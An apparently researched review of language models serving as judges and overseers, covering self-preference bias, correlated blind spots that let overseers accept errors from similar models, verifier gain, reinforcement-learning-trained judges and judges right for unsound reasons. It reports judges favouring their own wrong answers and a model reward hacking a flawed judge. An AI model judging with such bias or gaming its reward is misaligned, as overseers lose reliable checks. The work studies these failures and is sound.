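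For Qwen2.5-72B on MATH500, the two probabilities were 54% and 34%, a surplus of 20 percentage points. The model would therefore have shown most of its apparent self-preference for any wrong answer, not just its own. The estimate is based on only 20 problems, which shows that the 86.2% in the earlier study was also based on few cases.

Across 37,448 evaluations modelled on four earlier studies, the surplus was only about a tenth of the self-preference that the old measures would give, and about half of the individual results were no longer statistically significant. The largest models still had a surplus, however. Qwen2.5-72B had one on all three tests described above, and Llama-3.3-70B's was 23 points on MMLU.

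Even a surplus could arise because a judge repeats its mistake and chooses the answer that agrees with that mistake. To check this, Roytburg and colleagues limited the comparison to other models' answers with the same wrong conclusion. Averaged over the three tests, Qwen2.5-72B's surplus fell from 12.8 to 7.9 points, but Qwen2.5-32B's stayed at about 12. These judges therefore seem to favour something in the wording or argument of their own answers as well as the conclusion.

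Roytburg and colleagues also tested prompted reasoning and found its benefits inconsistent. The table shows averages calculated from their results for the same five ordinary models.

| Test | Votes for own wrong answer, no reasoning (%) | Votes for own wrong answer, with reasoning (%) | Surplus, no reasoning (points) | Surplus, with reasoning (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 37.8 | 36.9 | 2.1 | 8.5 |
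| MMLU | 56.3 | 60.2 | 12.8 | 2.7 |
| MBPP+ | 30.9 | 28.7 | 4.8 | 2.1 |

The results favour reasoning more than the researchers' summary suggests. The researchers report that self-preference rose on MMLU, but only the uncorrected rate rose. The surplus fell for all five models on that test, and in 11 of the 15 combinations of model and test. Three of the four increases were on MATH500, and two of those three models had fewer than 30 problems to compare in the condition without reasoning.

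The uncorrected rates are harder to reconcile with the large drops Chen and colleagues found, though different scoring may explain part of the gap. Chen and colleagues treat split verdicts as ties, so a judge that always picks whichever answer comes first has a harmful rate of 0%. Roytburg and colleagues average the judge's probabilities over both orders, so the same judge would get 50%.

Roytburg and colleagues used no reasoning-trained judges. Their results are evidence about whether writing out reasoning before a verdict helps, but they don't show what reasoning training does.

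### Questions without a single right answer

*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares reasoning-trained judges with an ordinary one, using 500 open-ended instructions from the AlpacaEval test. It measures self-preference as the share of comparisons that a judge awards to its own answers, minus the share that a panel of three other models awards to them. The panel is an imperfect standard, since it agreed with human annotators on 74 of 100 comparisons.

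All three judges in the table come from the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen base, and each compared its own answers with those of Llama-3.1-70B. The researchers removed the chains of thought from the reasoning-trained models' answers.

| Judge | Wins according to itself (%) | Wins according to the panel (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (ordinary) | 62.8 | 60.2 | +2.6 |
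| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 53.8 | 49.0 | +4.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 93.0 | 92.4 | +0.6 |

The paper concludes that reasoning-trained models are not necessarily less biased. This is fair, but its figures don't show that they are more biased either. If a judge and the panel disagree on a quarter of the questions, the standard error of each difference is about 2.2 points, so chance could explain the gap between the ordinary model and the distilled one. QwQ also had little room to overrate itself, since the panel gave it 92.4% of the wins.

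A small difference can hide many wrong verdicts, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. A judge that wrongly picked its own answer on 40 questions and wrongly picked the opponent's on 27 would have a difference of 13 in 500, or 2.6 percentage points. The prompt also asked for a single letter, and the researchers don't report whether the reasoning-trained models reasoned before answering. If they did not, the experiment tested them without the long reasoning they were trained to use.

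In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to compare only answers of equal quality. Gemini 2.5 Pro and a chat version of GPT-5 scored 20 models' answers to 100 AlpacaEval questions from 0 to 10. The models then judged pairs of answers whose average scores differed by at most 0.25 points.

Yang and colleagues measure this bias as how often a judge picks its own answer in both orders, minus how often it picks a given answer in both orders when neither answer is its own. For the thinking version of Qwen3-235B, the two figures were 47.6% and 35.2%, a bias of 12.4 points and the fifth highest of the 20. They suggest that stronger reasoning may make a model overconfident in its own solutions.

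Comparing the thinking and non-thinking versions of Qwen3-235B doesn't support this. Their biases were 12.4 and 9.0 points, and with a standard error of about 2.2 points on each figure, the gap could easily be chance. The most biased model, LongCat-Flash-Chat, had a bias of 30.7 points, and the researchers don't class it as a reasoning model. They also report biases for the thinking version of Qwen3-235B of up to 54 points on some kinds of question in one table and up to 86 in another, but figures that high can't average to 12.4.

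DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking had biases of about −10 points, which would suggest a bias against their own answers if they were reliable judges. But both were close to guessing, so their scores reveal little about whom they favour. When one answer was clearly better, they picked it only 55% and 51% of the time, respectively.

The subtraction also removes less than Yang and colleagues intend. For any pair of other models' answers, either one can serve as the given answer, so the baseline is on average half the share of pairs on which the judge gives the same verdict in both orders. This corrects for judges whose verdicts depend on the order of the answers, but not for a style that every judge favours. If judges in general favour LongCat's answers, LongCat could score high without favouring its own answers more than other judges do.

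### Whether the results conflict

Two of these studies tested R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, with opposite results. On MATH500, its harmful rate was less than half that of its ordinary counterpart (34.6% against 71.0%). On open-ended instructions, its measured bias was slightly larger.

Both results could be right. A judge that works through a math problem can discover that its own answer is wrong and choose the other one. Yang and colleagues' test includes a question about how to clean a showerhead, and when both answers describe acceptable methods, there may be no mistake to discover. The verdict then depends on taste, and further reasoning can justify the judge's preference as easily as correct it.

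Yang and colleagues' results from trying to reduce the bias fit this explanation. Asking four highly biased judges to explain their reasoning first sometimes made them slightly more biased. When the judges instead picked the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the majority of those picks decided the winner, the bias fell by 31.5% on average.

No study has yet isolated the effect of reasoning training on harmful self-preference. A suitable experiment would compare two models that differ only in reasoning training. Each would judge its own wrong answers and other models' equally wrong ones, with and without reasoning first.

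### The size of the effect in 2026

Current models still prefer their own answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, on 620 medical questions that practising doctors had asked. Each model answered every question, then ranked all eight answers without being told which model had written each one.

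For each answer, Ansari and colleagues subtracted the rank given by the model that wrote it from the average rank given by the other seven judges. Unlike Yang and colleagues' baseline, this accounts for broad appeal, because every judge ranks the same answer. All eight models, including those whose answers ranked near the bottom, favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 1.26).

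Part of the 1.22 gap is arithmetic, because when the other judges move their own answers up, they push a given judge's answer down. If every judge moved its own answer up by the same amount, a gap of 1.22 would mean each moved it up by about 1.07 places.

The effect was about half as large, between 0.53 and 0.62 places, when the judges ranked simulated doctor-patient conversations. It remained when the judges had no written criteria. Telling them who had written each answer reduced it slightly, by 0.09 places, so the bias doesn't depend on labels.

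These questions had no answer key, so the study can't separate legitimate from harmful self-preference. Still, it is unlikely that each of the eight models judges its own answers better than the other seven do. The experiment also didn't vary how much the judges reasoned or compare reasoning-trained judges with ordinary ones, so it measures the size of the bias in current models but doesn't identify its cause.

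### How much comes from style

A judge may prefer its own answers because it finds the writing familiar, without recognising itself as the author. *Beyond the Surface* tested this by having DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in the same style. Llama-3.1-8B's bias fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points when the style was "attractive", and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's fell from 8.4 to 5.9 when it was humorous. Style seems to account for a substantial part of the bias in these small ordinary models, though the stronger model's rewriting may also have evened out differences in quality.

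Familiarity could also make a judge favour answers from models in its own family. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Who Judges Matters*, using judges from four older open families: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. None of the judges was reasoning-trained, and none rated its own answers. On average, the same answers received 6.7 percentage points more support from a judge in their own family than from the other judges.

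When Awuni and colleagues compared a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others, Qwen appeared to have a bias of 16 points and Yi none, because Qwen's answers were better on average and Yi's were worse. When they held the answers fixed, each family had a bias of 7.6 points.

The researchers measured familiarity by calculating the probability each judge assigned to the words of each answer. On average, judges gave tokens in their own family's answers about twice the probability they gave tokens in other families' answers. Adding this measure to the statistical model reduced the effect of a shared family by 61%. A broader measure of how similar the answers were in meaning and style had no predictive value, but it doesn't capture details such as lists and hedging.

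The probability of a text depends on its claims as well as its wording, so the 61% measures more than style. It doesn't prove that familiarity causes the preference, but it suggests that replacing a judge with a different model from the same family won't fully remove the bias.

Familiarity may also lead judges from different model families to share a preference for model-written text. Ansari and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues in which model judges preferred model-written clinical answers to human-written ones. The preference seemed to depend on length and language, and long answers scored well even when the researchers paired them with unrelated questions. Comparing a judge with other model judges, as Ansari and colleagues do, can't detect a preference that all the judges share.

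## Accepting errors from models that reason alike

Suppose a model has to count the ways to seat five people at a round table, where rotations count as the same seating. The right answer is 4! = 24, but the model ignores rotations and answers 5! = 120. An overseer that makes the same mistake will also get 120 and pass the solution. This differs from self-preference, in which a judge favours its own answer over a rival's. Here there is no rival answer, and the overseer would pass 120 whoever wrote it.

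A model checking its own work has the same blind spots it had when it produced that work, and it may share many of them with related models. This may be one reason the models on DeltaBench did worse at judging their own chains. Lu and colleagues tested the idea on a large scale in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* and concluded that reasoning training makes models less useful for checking their own solutions and more useful for checking those of other model families.

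### Why accuracy can mislead

An overseer can be accurate simply because the solver is usually right and the overseer accepts nearly everything. Lu and colleagues therefore rely on verifier gain. Let *p* be the solver's accuracy, *t* the share of right solutions that the overseer accepts, and *f* the share of wrong ones that it accepts. The accepted solutions then consist of *pt* right ones and (1 − *p*)*f* wrong ones, so

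gain = *pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*) − *p* = *p*(1 − *p*)(*t* − *f*) / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

The gain is zero when the overseer accepts wrong solutions as readily as right ones (*t* = *f*). The table shows two hypothetical overseers checking 1,000 solutions, of which 900 are right.

| Overseer | Right solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Accuracy (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
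| Shares the solver's blind spots | 882 | 90 | 89.2 | 0.7 |
| Has different blind spots | 765 | 20 | 84.5 | 7.5 |

The second overseer is less accurate because it rejects 135 correct solutions, but its gain is about ten times as large. It also needs more attempts from the solver, an average of 1.27 per accepted solution compared with 1.03. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, verifier gain predicted well how much a solver improved when the researchers kept sampling until the overseer accepted a solution.

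### Checking oneself, relatives and strangers

Lu and colleagues used 37 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, which they sorted into the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek families. Sixteen were base models, and the other 21 had gone through post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant or a reasoner. The nine benchmarks covered mathematics, science, social science, common sense and three kinds of generated problem: Sudoku, matrix multiplication and logical formulas.

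Each overseer read a question and a solver's response, wrote an analysis and ended with "correct" or "incorrect". It was instructed to consider whether the reasoning was sound, so it saw more than the final answer. The responses probably included long chains of thought, since Lu and colleagues describe DeepSeek's outputs as long chains with backtracking. But the study scored verdicts only against the correctness of the final answer, so it doesn't show whether overseers noticed bad reasoning behind right answers.

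Overseers were more likely to accept wrong solutions from themselves or their own model family than from other families, and the gains from their oversight were smaller in those cases. This difference matters more than the overall rate of false acceptance, because models tend to be lenient whichever model wrote the solution. *Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* reports that they accept correct solutions more reliably than they reject wrong ones.

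Lu and colleagues compared the base and post-trained versions of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. After post-training, models in both families accepted more of their own wrong solutions and gained less from checking their own work, although they rejected fewer of their correct solutions. The same happened when Qwen3 models checked other models in their family. When models checked solutions from other families, post-training raised the gains substantially, especially for Qwen3.

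Greater leniency would produce more false acceptances and fewer false alarms. The models may therefore have become more lenient towards their own solutions without becoming worse at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones.

### Similar solutions

Lu and colleagues' first explanation is that overseers accept solutions that resemble their own. They used a text-embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers, to measure how similar two models' solutions to the same problems were. They compared 12 post-trained models with at most 14 billion parameters each.

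Overseers accepted more of a solver's wrong answers when the two models' solutions were more alike, both within and across families. Across families, the gain also fell as similarity rose, but within families the gains were too small to show a clear pattern. A second measure, based on the probability that the overseer assigned to the solver's text, gave the same results across families.

An embedding reflects a solution's topic and wording, so two solutions can have similar embeddings without containing the same mistake. The correlation therefore doesn't show whether overseers repeat the solver's error or trust a familiar style. Skill may also explain part of the correlation, because strong reasoning-trained models may write alike and a strong solver's errors are hard for any overseer to catch.

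### Checks the solver has already made

The second explanation is that some models check their work while solving, which leaves few errors for a later check to find. The Qwen3 and DeepSeek models, which often write such checks into their solutions, gained almost nothing from judging their own work. The Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models, which rarely do, gained something.

This explanation also depends on the model having blind spots, meaning mistakes it tends to miss every time it checks. Without them, a second check would still help. Suppose a model makes 40 mistakes and its own checking catches half of them. If it missed the other 20 by chance, a second check of the same quality would catch about 10 more.

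Models repeat some mistakes consistently. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 50 answers per question that students had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. On 77% of the graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time, and that answer was wrong for 48% of these questions. If GPT-4.1 checked one of these wrong answers by solving the question again, it would usually accept it.

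GPT-4.1 isn't a reasoning-trained model, so models can make such consistent errors without that training. Prompting the smaller GPT-4.1 mini to reason step by step reduced the share of its consistent answers that were wrong from 39% to 28%.

The self-checking habit can't explain all of Lu and colleagues' results either. Qwen2.5 models rarely check their work while solving problems, yet the post-trained ones also gained less from judging their own solutions than the base models did.

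### Whether reasoning training is the cause

Besides changing how a base model reasons, post-training teaches it to follow instructions, and this may explain some of the improvement in checking models from other families. Lu and colleagues attribute the changes mainly to reinforcement learning of the kind used for DeepSeek-R1, because both Qwen families went through it. But the post-trained Qwen2.5 models don't normally write long chains of thought, and other studies use them as the ordinary models in matched pairs. The abstract of another version of the paper, *Beyond Solving*, mentions only "post-training" as the cause, which is the safer description.

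The decline in self-checking is also harder to interpret because the solver changed along with the overseer. Post-training raised solving accuracy by an average of 8.2% for Qwen2.5 and 35.4% for Qwen3, and a better solver leaves less to gain from checking. For example, an overseer that accepts 90% of right solutions and 30% of wrong ones has a gain of 25 points when the solver is right half the time, but only about 9 points when the solver is right 85% of the time.

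This arithmetic can't explain why the models accepted a larger share of their wrong solutions. Post-training had probably removed many of the obvious mistakes, so the remaining ones may have been harder to catch. Researchers could separate this effect from a change in the models' judgment by having the base and post-trained versions judge the same set of wrong solutions.

The four DeepSeek models allow a closer comparison because they are Qwen models distilled from R1. They share much of their origin with Qwen2.5 and differ from its post-trained versions mainly in reasoning training. The Qwen2.5 models improved somewhat by checking themselves, but the DeepSeek models did not. This fits Lu and colleagues' conclusion, though better problem solving and fewer easy mistakes could again explain some of the difference.

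### Shared errors across companies

Choosing an overseer from another company helps only if the two companies' models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this with the published answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. On Helm, a leaderboard run by Stanford, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On a second leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

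Random choice is a low baseline, because some wrong options are more plausible than others and unrelated models would also tend to pick them. But models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

Such agreement causes false acceptances when an overseer solves the question itself and compares answers. Suppose the overseer is wrong on half of the questions that the solver gets wrong. If they give the same answer on 60% of the questions they both get wrong, the overseer passes 30% of the solver's wrong answers. If they agreed only at the chance rate of one-third, it would pass 17%. Kim and colleagues used some models' answers to grade others and found that each judge gave weaker models too much credit, especially those from its own company.

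Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that allows for accuracy, since two good models agree often just by being right:

*κ* = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

The expected agreement is how often two models with the same accuracies would agree if their errors were unrelated. Two models that each answer 70% of four-option questions correctly would then agree on a right answer 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time and on a wrong one 0.3 × 0.3 × 1/3 = 3% of the time, or 52% in total. If they actually agree 76% of the time, *κ* is 0.5. The full measure also uses the probability that each model gives to every option.

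Nine ordinary models then marked other models' written answers as right or wrong without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as right and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%).

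Goel and colleagues studied 130 models and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they compared only models from different developers. They did not establish why. However, *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) found that pairs of models still gave different answers to between 16% and 76% of the questions on a broad test, and that even models of similar accuracy disagreed substantially.

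### Panels of current models

A panel of overseers is less able to outvote one model's blind spot when the models tend to make the same errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges on 400 pairs of answers from RewardBench. Each judge was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation (*ρ*) of 0.56. When one judge was wrong, another was also wrong about 60% of the time, compared with the 8% expected if their errors were independent.

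A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

*n*<sub>eff</sub> = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) = 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4.

Choosing judges from different companies did not clearly reduce shared errors. The average error correlation was 0.42 among leading models from different companies and 0.40 among three Gemini models. Between leading models and small open ones, it was only 0.07, so adding five small models to six leading ones raised the equivalent number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But independent errors are of limited value if the added judges are wrong much more often, and the majority verdict of this mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the majority verdict of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5.

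Some of the shared errors may be mistakes in the answer key. If 4% of the reference labels were wrong, and each judge independently misjudged another 4% of pairs, the judges would appear to be about 92% accurate, with an error correlation of about 0.46. Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of wrong labels only on their small open models, where it was minor. The effect could be much larger for judges that make few mistakes of their own.

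A similar doubt applies to *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026). In that study, language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of Jev, a grading model, even when they reasoned at high effort. The study counted disagreements with human raters as errors, and it lists unstated grading conventions, disagreement among the raters and shared training data as possible causes.

None of these studies isolates the effect of reasoning training. Hossain and colleagues came closest when they used reinforcement learning to train three small models as judges, which slightly lowered the correlation between the models' errors, from 0.17 to 0.15. But the training lasted only 100 steps, used about 200 pairs from the same collection as the test, and did not teach the models to solve problems at length.

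### Distillation between families

A model's name does not always show its origin. Lu and colleagues count Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek as separate families even though their DeepSeek models started out as Qwen models. On Helm, Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public link between the two models.

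Distillation could also make models from different companies less independent, because a student learns from its teacher's outputs. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts. It then trained separate copies of a Mistral and a Qwen model on each set of answers, and had the teachers judge the students against each other.

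GPT-4o and Gemini each favoured their own students. Their average bias score with Mistral students was 23.6%, which would result if each student won about 62% of comparisons when its own teacher judged and 38% when the other teacher did. The score for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 was close to zero. Because the score measures only how far the two judges' preferences differ, this could mean either that both were impartial or that they shared the same preferences.

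Those results concern preferences between answers to open-ended prompts, but students can inherit weaknesses in reasoning too. *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (2025) trained small Qwen2.5 models only on correct solutions from three reasoning-trained teachers. One teacher, AM-Thinking-32B, was worse than the other two at recovering from misleading reasoning, and its students were worse at it than theirs. Filtering out a teacher's wrong answers may therefore not stop its students from inheriting its weaknesses.

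Whether a student model learns a specific error from its teacher depends on the training method. In *ErrOPD* (2026), a teacher inserted a made-up product code at one position in 18.5% of its lists. Students trained to cover everything the teacher might write put a made-up code at that position in 12.3% of lists. Students trained mainly to avoid writing what the teacher would not write never put one there.

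These experiments make it plausible that a shared teacher gives models from different companies the same blind spots. No one seems to have tested directly whether an overseer is more likely to accept errors from a solver that had the same teacher.

### Checking by another route

A shared blind spot does less harm when the overseer can check a solution without retracing the solver's steps. Lu and colleagues found larger gains on Sudoku, logical formulas and mathematics than on knowledge questions. An overseer can check a completed Sudoku just by looking for repeated digits and comparing the grid with the original puzzle. But it has to know a fact to check it from memory, and a model that got the fact wrong as a solver will probably get it wrong again as an overseer.

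A different model may be a more skilled checker as well as a more independent one. *PROVE* (2026) had models answer questions about medical images and measured how well a checker ranked wrong answers as more suspicious than right ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Checks by a different model scored 0.821 and self-checks scored 0.726. But GPT-5.4 did the cross-model checking, and it scored 0.801 on its own answers, while the other models scored about 0.64 on theirs. Much of the benefit of cross-model checking may therefore come from GPT-5.4's skill.

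The same model can also help as an overseer if it has something new to work with. *VeriHarness* (2026), which deals with long tasks for agents, lists several ways to help the overseer: comparing several attempts and investigating where they differ, concentrating on one claim at a time, and looking up a source or repeating a calculation. But a blind spot can survive if no check addresses the claim that depends on it. In the seating problem, a model could test its formula on three people. The formula gives 3! = 6, but three people can sit around a table in only 2 distinct ways. This test would reveal the mistake, but only if the model chose to check the formula.

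## Training a model to judge, and training on its judgements

Most of the overseers described so far were trained to solve problems, and judged with whatever skill carried over. A developer can instead reward a model for judging well. This might remove some of the faults, since a judge that trusts a familiar style or approves an answer that is right by luck would receive less reward. In 2025 several groups trained judges this way, and the judges picked the better answer more often. But some faults remained after training, and one of them can get worse.

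### How the training works

The training procedure resembles reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The judge reads a question and two answers, writes out its reasoning and names the better answer. A program then compares the verdict with a known label and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The hard part is getting enough reliable labels, especially for questions without an answer key.

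In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) avoided human labelling by building pairs of answers in which they already knew which was worse. For 5,000 competition mathematics problems, the worse answer was a solution with a wrong result. For 17,000 requests that people had sent to a chatbot, they had a model alter each request and answer the altered version, then used this reply as the worse answer to the original. They trained the judge on each pair in both orders.

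The table compares the trained judge with the ordinary model it started from, a version of that model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and R1 itself. The first column covers pairs of answers where a program or answer key can determine which is right, and the second covers pairs that people compared. JudgeBench contains difficult questions and counts a verdict only if the judge is right with the two answers shown in either order.

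| Judge | Checkable answers (%) | Human preferences (%) | JudgeBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 65.7 | 65.9 | 48.6 |
| R1-distilled Llama-70B | 71.1 | 66.1 | 46.0 |
| J1-Llama-70B | 72.9 | 66.3 | 60.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 76.5 | 68.0 | 68.9 |

Training a model to imitate R1's problem-solving produced most of the gain on checkable answers but none on JudgeBench, where training it to judge added 11 points. The 8-billion-parameter versions show the same pattern on JudgeBench, with 32.3% for the original model, 30.5% for the one trained to imitate R1, and 42.0% for J1. Part of J1's advantage on JudgeBench may come from training on each pair of answers in both orders, since the benchmark penalises a judge whose verdict depends on the order.

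Neither kind of training helped much in predicting what people prefer. On questions with checkable answers, J1 gained most in mathematics, the only checkable subject in its training (13 points, against 5 to 7 for the other subjects).

*JudgeLRM* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to judge 100,000 pairs of answers labelled by GPT-4. The model scored both answers from 1 to 10. It earned 2 points for ranking them as GPT-4 had and lost 1.5 otherwise, with smaller bonuses for matching GPT-4's scores. On a separate test with human labels, its F1 score was 75.1, compared with 59.8 for the model before this training and 68.0 for a copy trained to imitate the same GPT-4 labels.

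Because the imitating copy gave its scores first and explained them afterwards, its disadvantage in this comparison could come from either the lack of reinforcement learning or the lack of reasoning before the verdict.

### Separating the reward from the reasoning

*StepWiser* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested the two changes separately. Its judge reads a solution one passage at a time and decides whether each passage contains an error. The table shows average F1 scores on ProcessBench for judges that started from the same models.

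| Training | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating labels, no reasoning | 24.1 | 35.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, no reasoning | 34.3 | 47.9 |
| Reinforcement learning with reasoning | 36.2 | 60.5 |

Reinforcement learning improved both the smaller and the larger judge. Reasoning before the verdict added only 2 points for the smaller judge but nearly 13 for the larger one, perhaps because the larger model reasons well enough to benefit.

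The mix of labels also mattered. When 56.5% of the training passages were labelled "correct" instead of 50%, the larger judge's score fell from 60.5 to 47.9. A judge can get more reward by passing most passages when most are labelled "correct", and Xiong and colleagues found that theirs became too lenient as a result. Leniency can therefore come from the training data as well as from a failure to understand the solution.

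The labels came from the solver's attempts to reach the answer, 16 of them from the end of each passage. In the version shown above, a passage was labelled correct if the success rate after it was more than 80% of the rate before it. For example, if 10 attempts succeeded from the point before a passage, the passage was labelled correct if 9 succeeded from the point after it, but wrong if only 7 did.

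These labels are based on answers, like those used for many process reward models. A judge trained to match them after reasoning at length could therefore learn the same habit of accepting wrong steps when the answer is right.

Human labels for each step avoid this problem, and a reasoning-trained model may need very few of them. In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) had QwQ-32B-Preview check solutions step by step. They kept 1,000 of its chains in which every verdict matched the human label, and trained other reasoning models to imitate them. This used about 8,000 step labels, roughly 1% of the number they used to train an ordinary classifier. Their 14-billion-parameter judge still did better than a classifier built on the same model.

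Their smallest judge, with 1.5 billion parameters, gained more than 70 points of F1 on the harder half of ProcessBench. A gain this large can't come only from finding errors better. Before the training, the models often solved the problem instead of checking the solution, or repeated themselves until they reached the length limit, so they gave no usable verdict. He et al. had also seen distilled models answer the original problem on DeltaBench, and this result suggests that a little training largely fixes this.

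Khalifa and colleagues also tried a looser filter, which kept any chain whose last verdict matched the correctness of the final answer. This filter kept almost twice as many chains (128,000 compared with 65,000), but training on them produced a much worse judge. A chain can end in the right verdict after misjudging several steps, and a model trained to imitate it learns those mistakes.

### Faults that survive

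The order of the answers still affects trained judges. J1-70B changed its verdict on about 21% of pairs when Whitehouse and colleagues swapped the answers. On checkable answers, the untrained 8-billion-parameter model changed 44% of its verdicts and the J1 version changed 37%. Rewarding the judge only when it was right in both orders lowered this to 29% and hardly affected its accuracy in a single order. JudgeLRM also improved, from 77.1% consistent verdicts to 84.5%, but the verdicts that changed favoured the second answer about twice as often as the first.

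A developer can remove the effect of order by having the judge score each answer separately. Whitehouse and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter judge to do this. It chose the better answer in 53.8% of the checkable pairs, while the judge with the stricter reward did so in both orders for 43.9%. The remaining problem was that about 9% of its results were ties.

Khalifa and colleagues noticed a different fault in step-by-step judging. Once their judge had called one step wrong, it became more likely to call the next ones wrong too.

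### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A judge choosing between two answers will be right half the time by luck, even if its reason is poor. It will be right more often if that reason correlates with quality. A correct choice gets the same reward whether the judge relied on a poor reason or found the real difference between the answers.

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measures how often a judge picks the better reply for the wrong reason. In one example, someone says that a presentation went terribly. One reply is sympathetic, and the other is clinical and tells the person to practise more. The judge correctly prefers the sympathetic reply, but only because it has a bulleted list.

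For each pair of answers in three existing tests, Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote a reference explanation of why one was better, drawing on human reviews where they existed. Gemini then checked whether each judge's explanation contained the same main reasons. The table shows results on one of the tests, HelpSteer3, for two Qwen3 models before and after training. The "unsound" columns give the share of right verdicts whose reasons did not match the reference.

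| Reward | 8B: right verdicts (%) | 8B: unsound (%) | 14B: right verdicts (%) | 14B: unsound (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 72.9 | 45.8 | 74.1 | 40.0 |
| For the verdict | 72.9 | 44.6 | 75.5 | 46.9 |
| For verdict and reasons together | 73.1 | 34.6 | 76.3 | 29.2 |

Rewarding only the verdict made the larger judge slightly more accurate but its reasons worse. The share of all pairs on which it had both the right verdict and matching reasons fell from 44.5% to 40.1%. Its reasons also got worse by about 9 points on each of the other two tests. The smaller judge changed little. Rewarding the verdict only when the reasons matched improved both judges' reasons without reducing their accuracy.

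Reasoning in general doesn't seem to be the cause. The thinking version of Qwen3-4B gave unsound reasons for 34.9% of its correct verdicts, compared with 44.8% for the ordinary version, although the two were equally accurate. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also gave better reasons when they thought first. DeepSeek-V3.2 was an exception. Its reasons were unsound 29.5% of the time with thinking and 24.9% without.

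"Unsound" is a harsh word for some of these cases, because one answer can be better than another in several ways, and a judge gets no credit for a valid reason that is missing from the reference. Lai and colleagues also used Gemini 3 Pro to write the reference explanations for training, so their judges may have partly learned to give the reasons Gemini would give.

Comparisons with reasons written by people also show that two judges can choose the same answer for different reasons. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, split human reviewers' explanations into separate points and counted how many of them a judge's five main reasons covered. In one case, a user wanted short advertisements of at most 100 characters. The reviewers noted that one answer broke the limit and left out the product's name. OpenAI's o3 found both faults. The smaller o3-mini chose the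 same winner but praised the winner's layout and did not count the characters, so it matched none of the reviewers' four points.

The two models were about equally accurate overall, but o3-mini's coverage of the human reasons was almost 50% lower. Even the best models covered only about 40% of those reasons. Rewarding the verdict alone made coverage decline during training, but when Wang and colleagues multiplied the verdict reward by a score for the reasons, coverage rose from 25% to 37%. Shao and colleagues' second checker plays a similar role to that score, but for proofs.

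### When the judge supplies the reward

A judge that is right for the wrong reasons may do little harm in a one-off test, but it becomes a bigger problem when a developer uses its scores to train another model. If the judge scores answers with lists higher, the other model learns to write lists, whether or not they help. Its scores then rise while its answers stay the same or get worse, which researchers call reward hacking.

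Lai and colleagues saw signs of this with two judges of nearly equal accuracy. Qwen3-14B judged 74.1% of the HelpSteer3 pairs correctly, and RRM-32B, a specialised judge, 74.7%. But RRM-32B gave unsound reasons for 59% of its correct verdicts, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. Each judge then supplied the reward for training a copy of Qwen3-8B. Both copies earned steadily higher rewards, but the one trained by Qwen3-14B kept improving on outside tests, while the one trained by RRM-32B collapsed. The comparison included only two judges, which also differed in size and training, so it can't prove that the unsound reasons caused the collapse.

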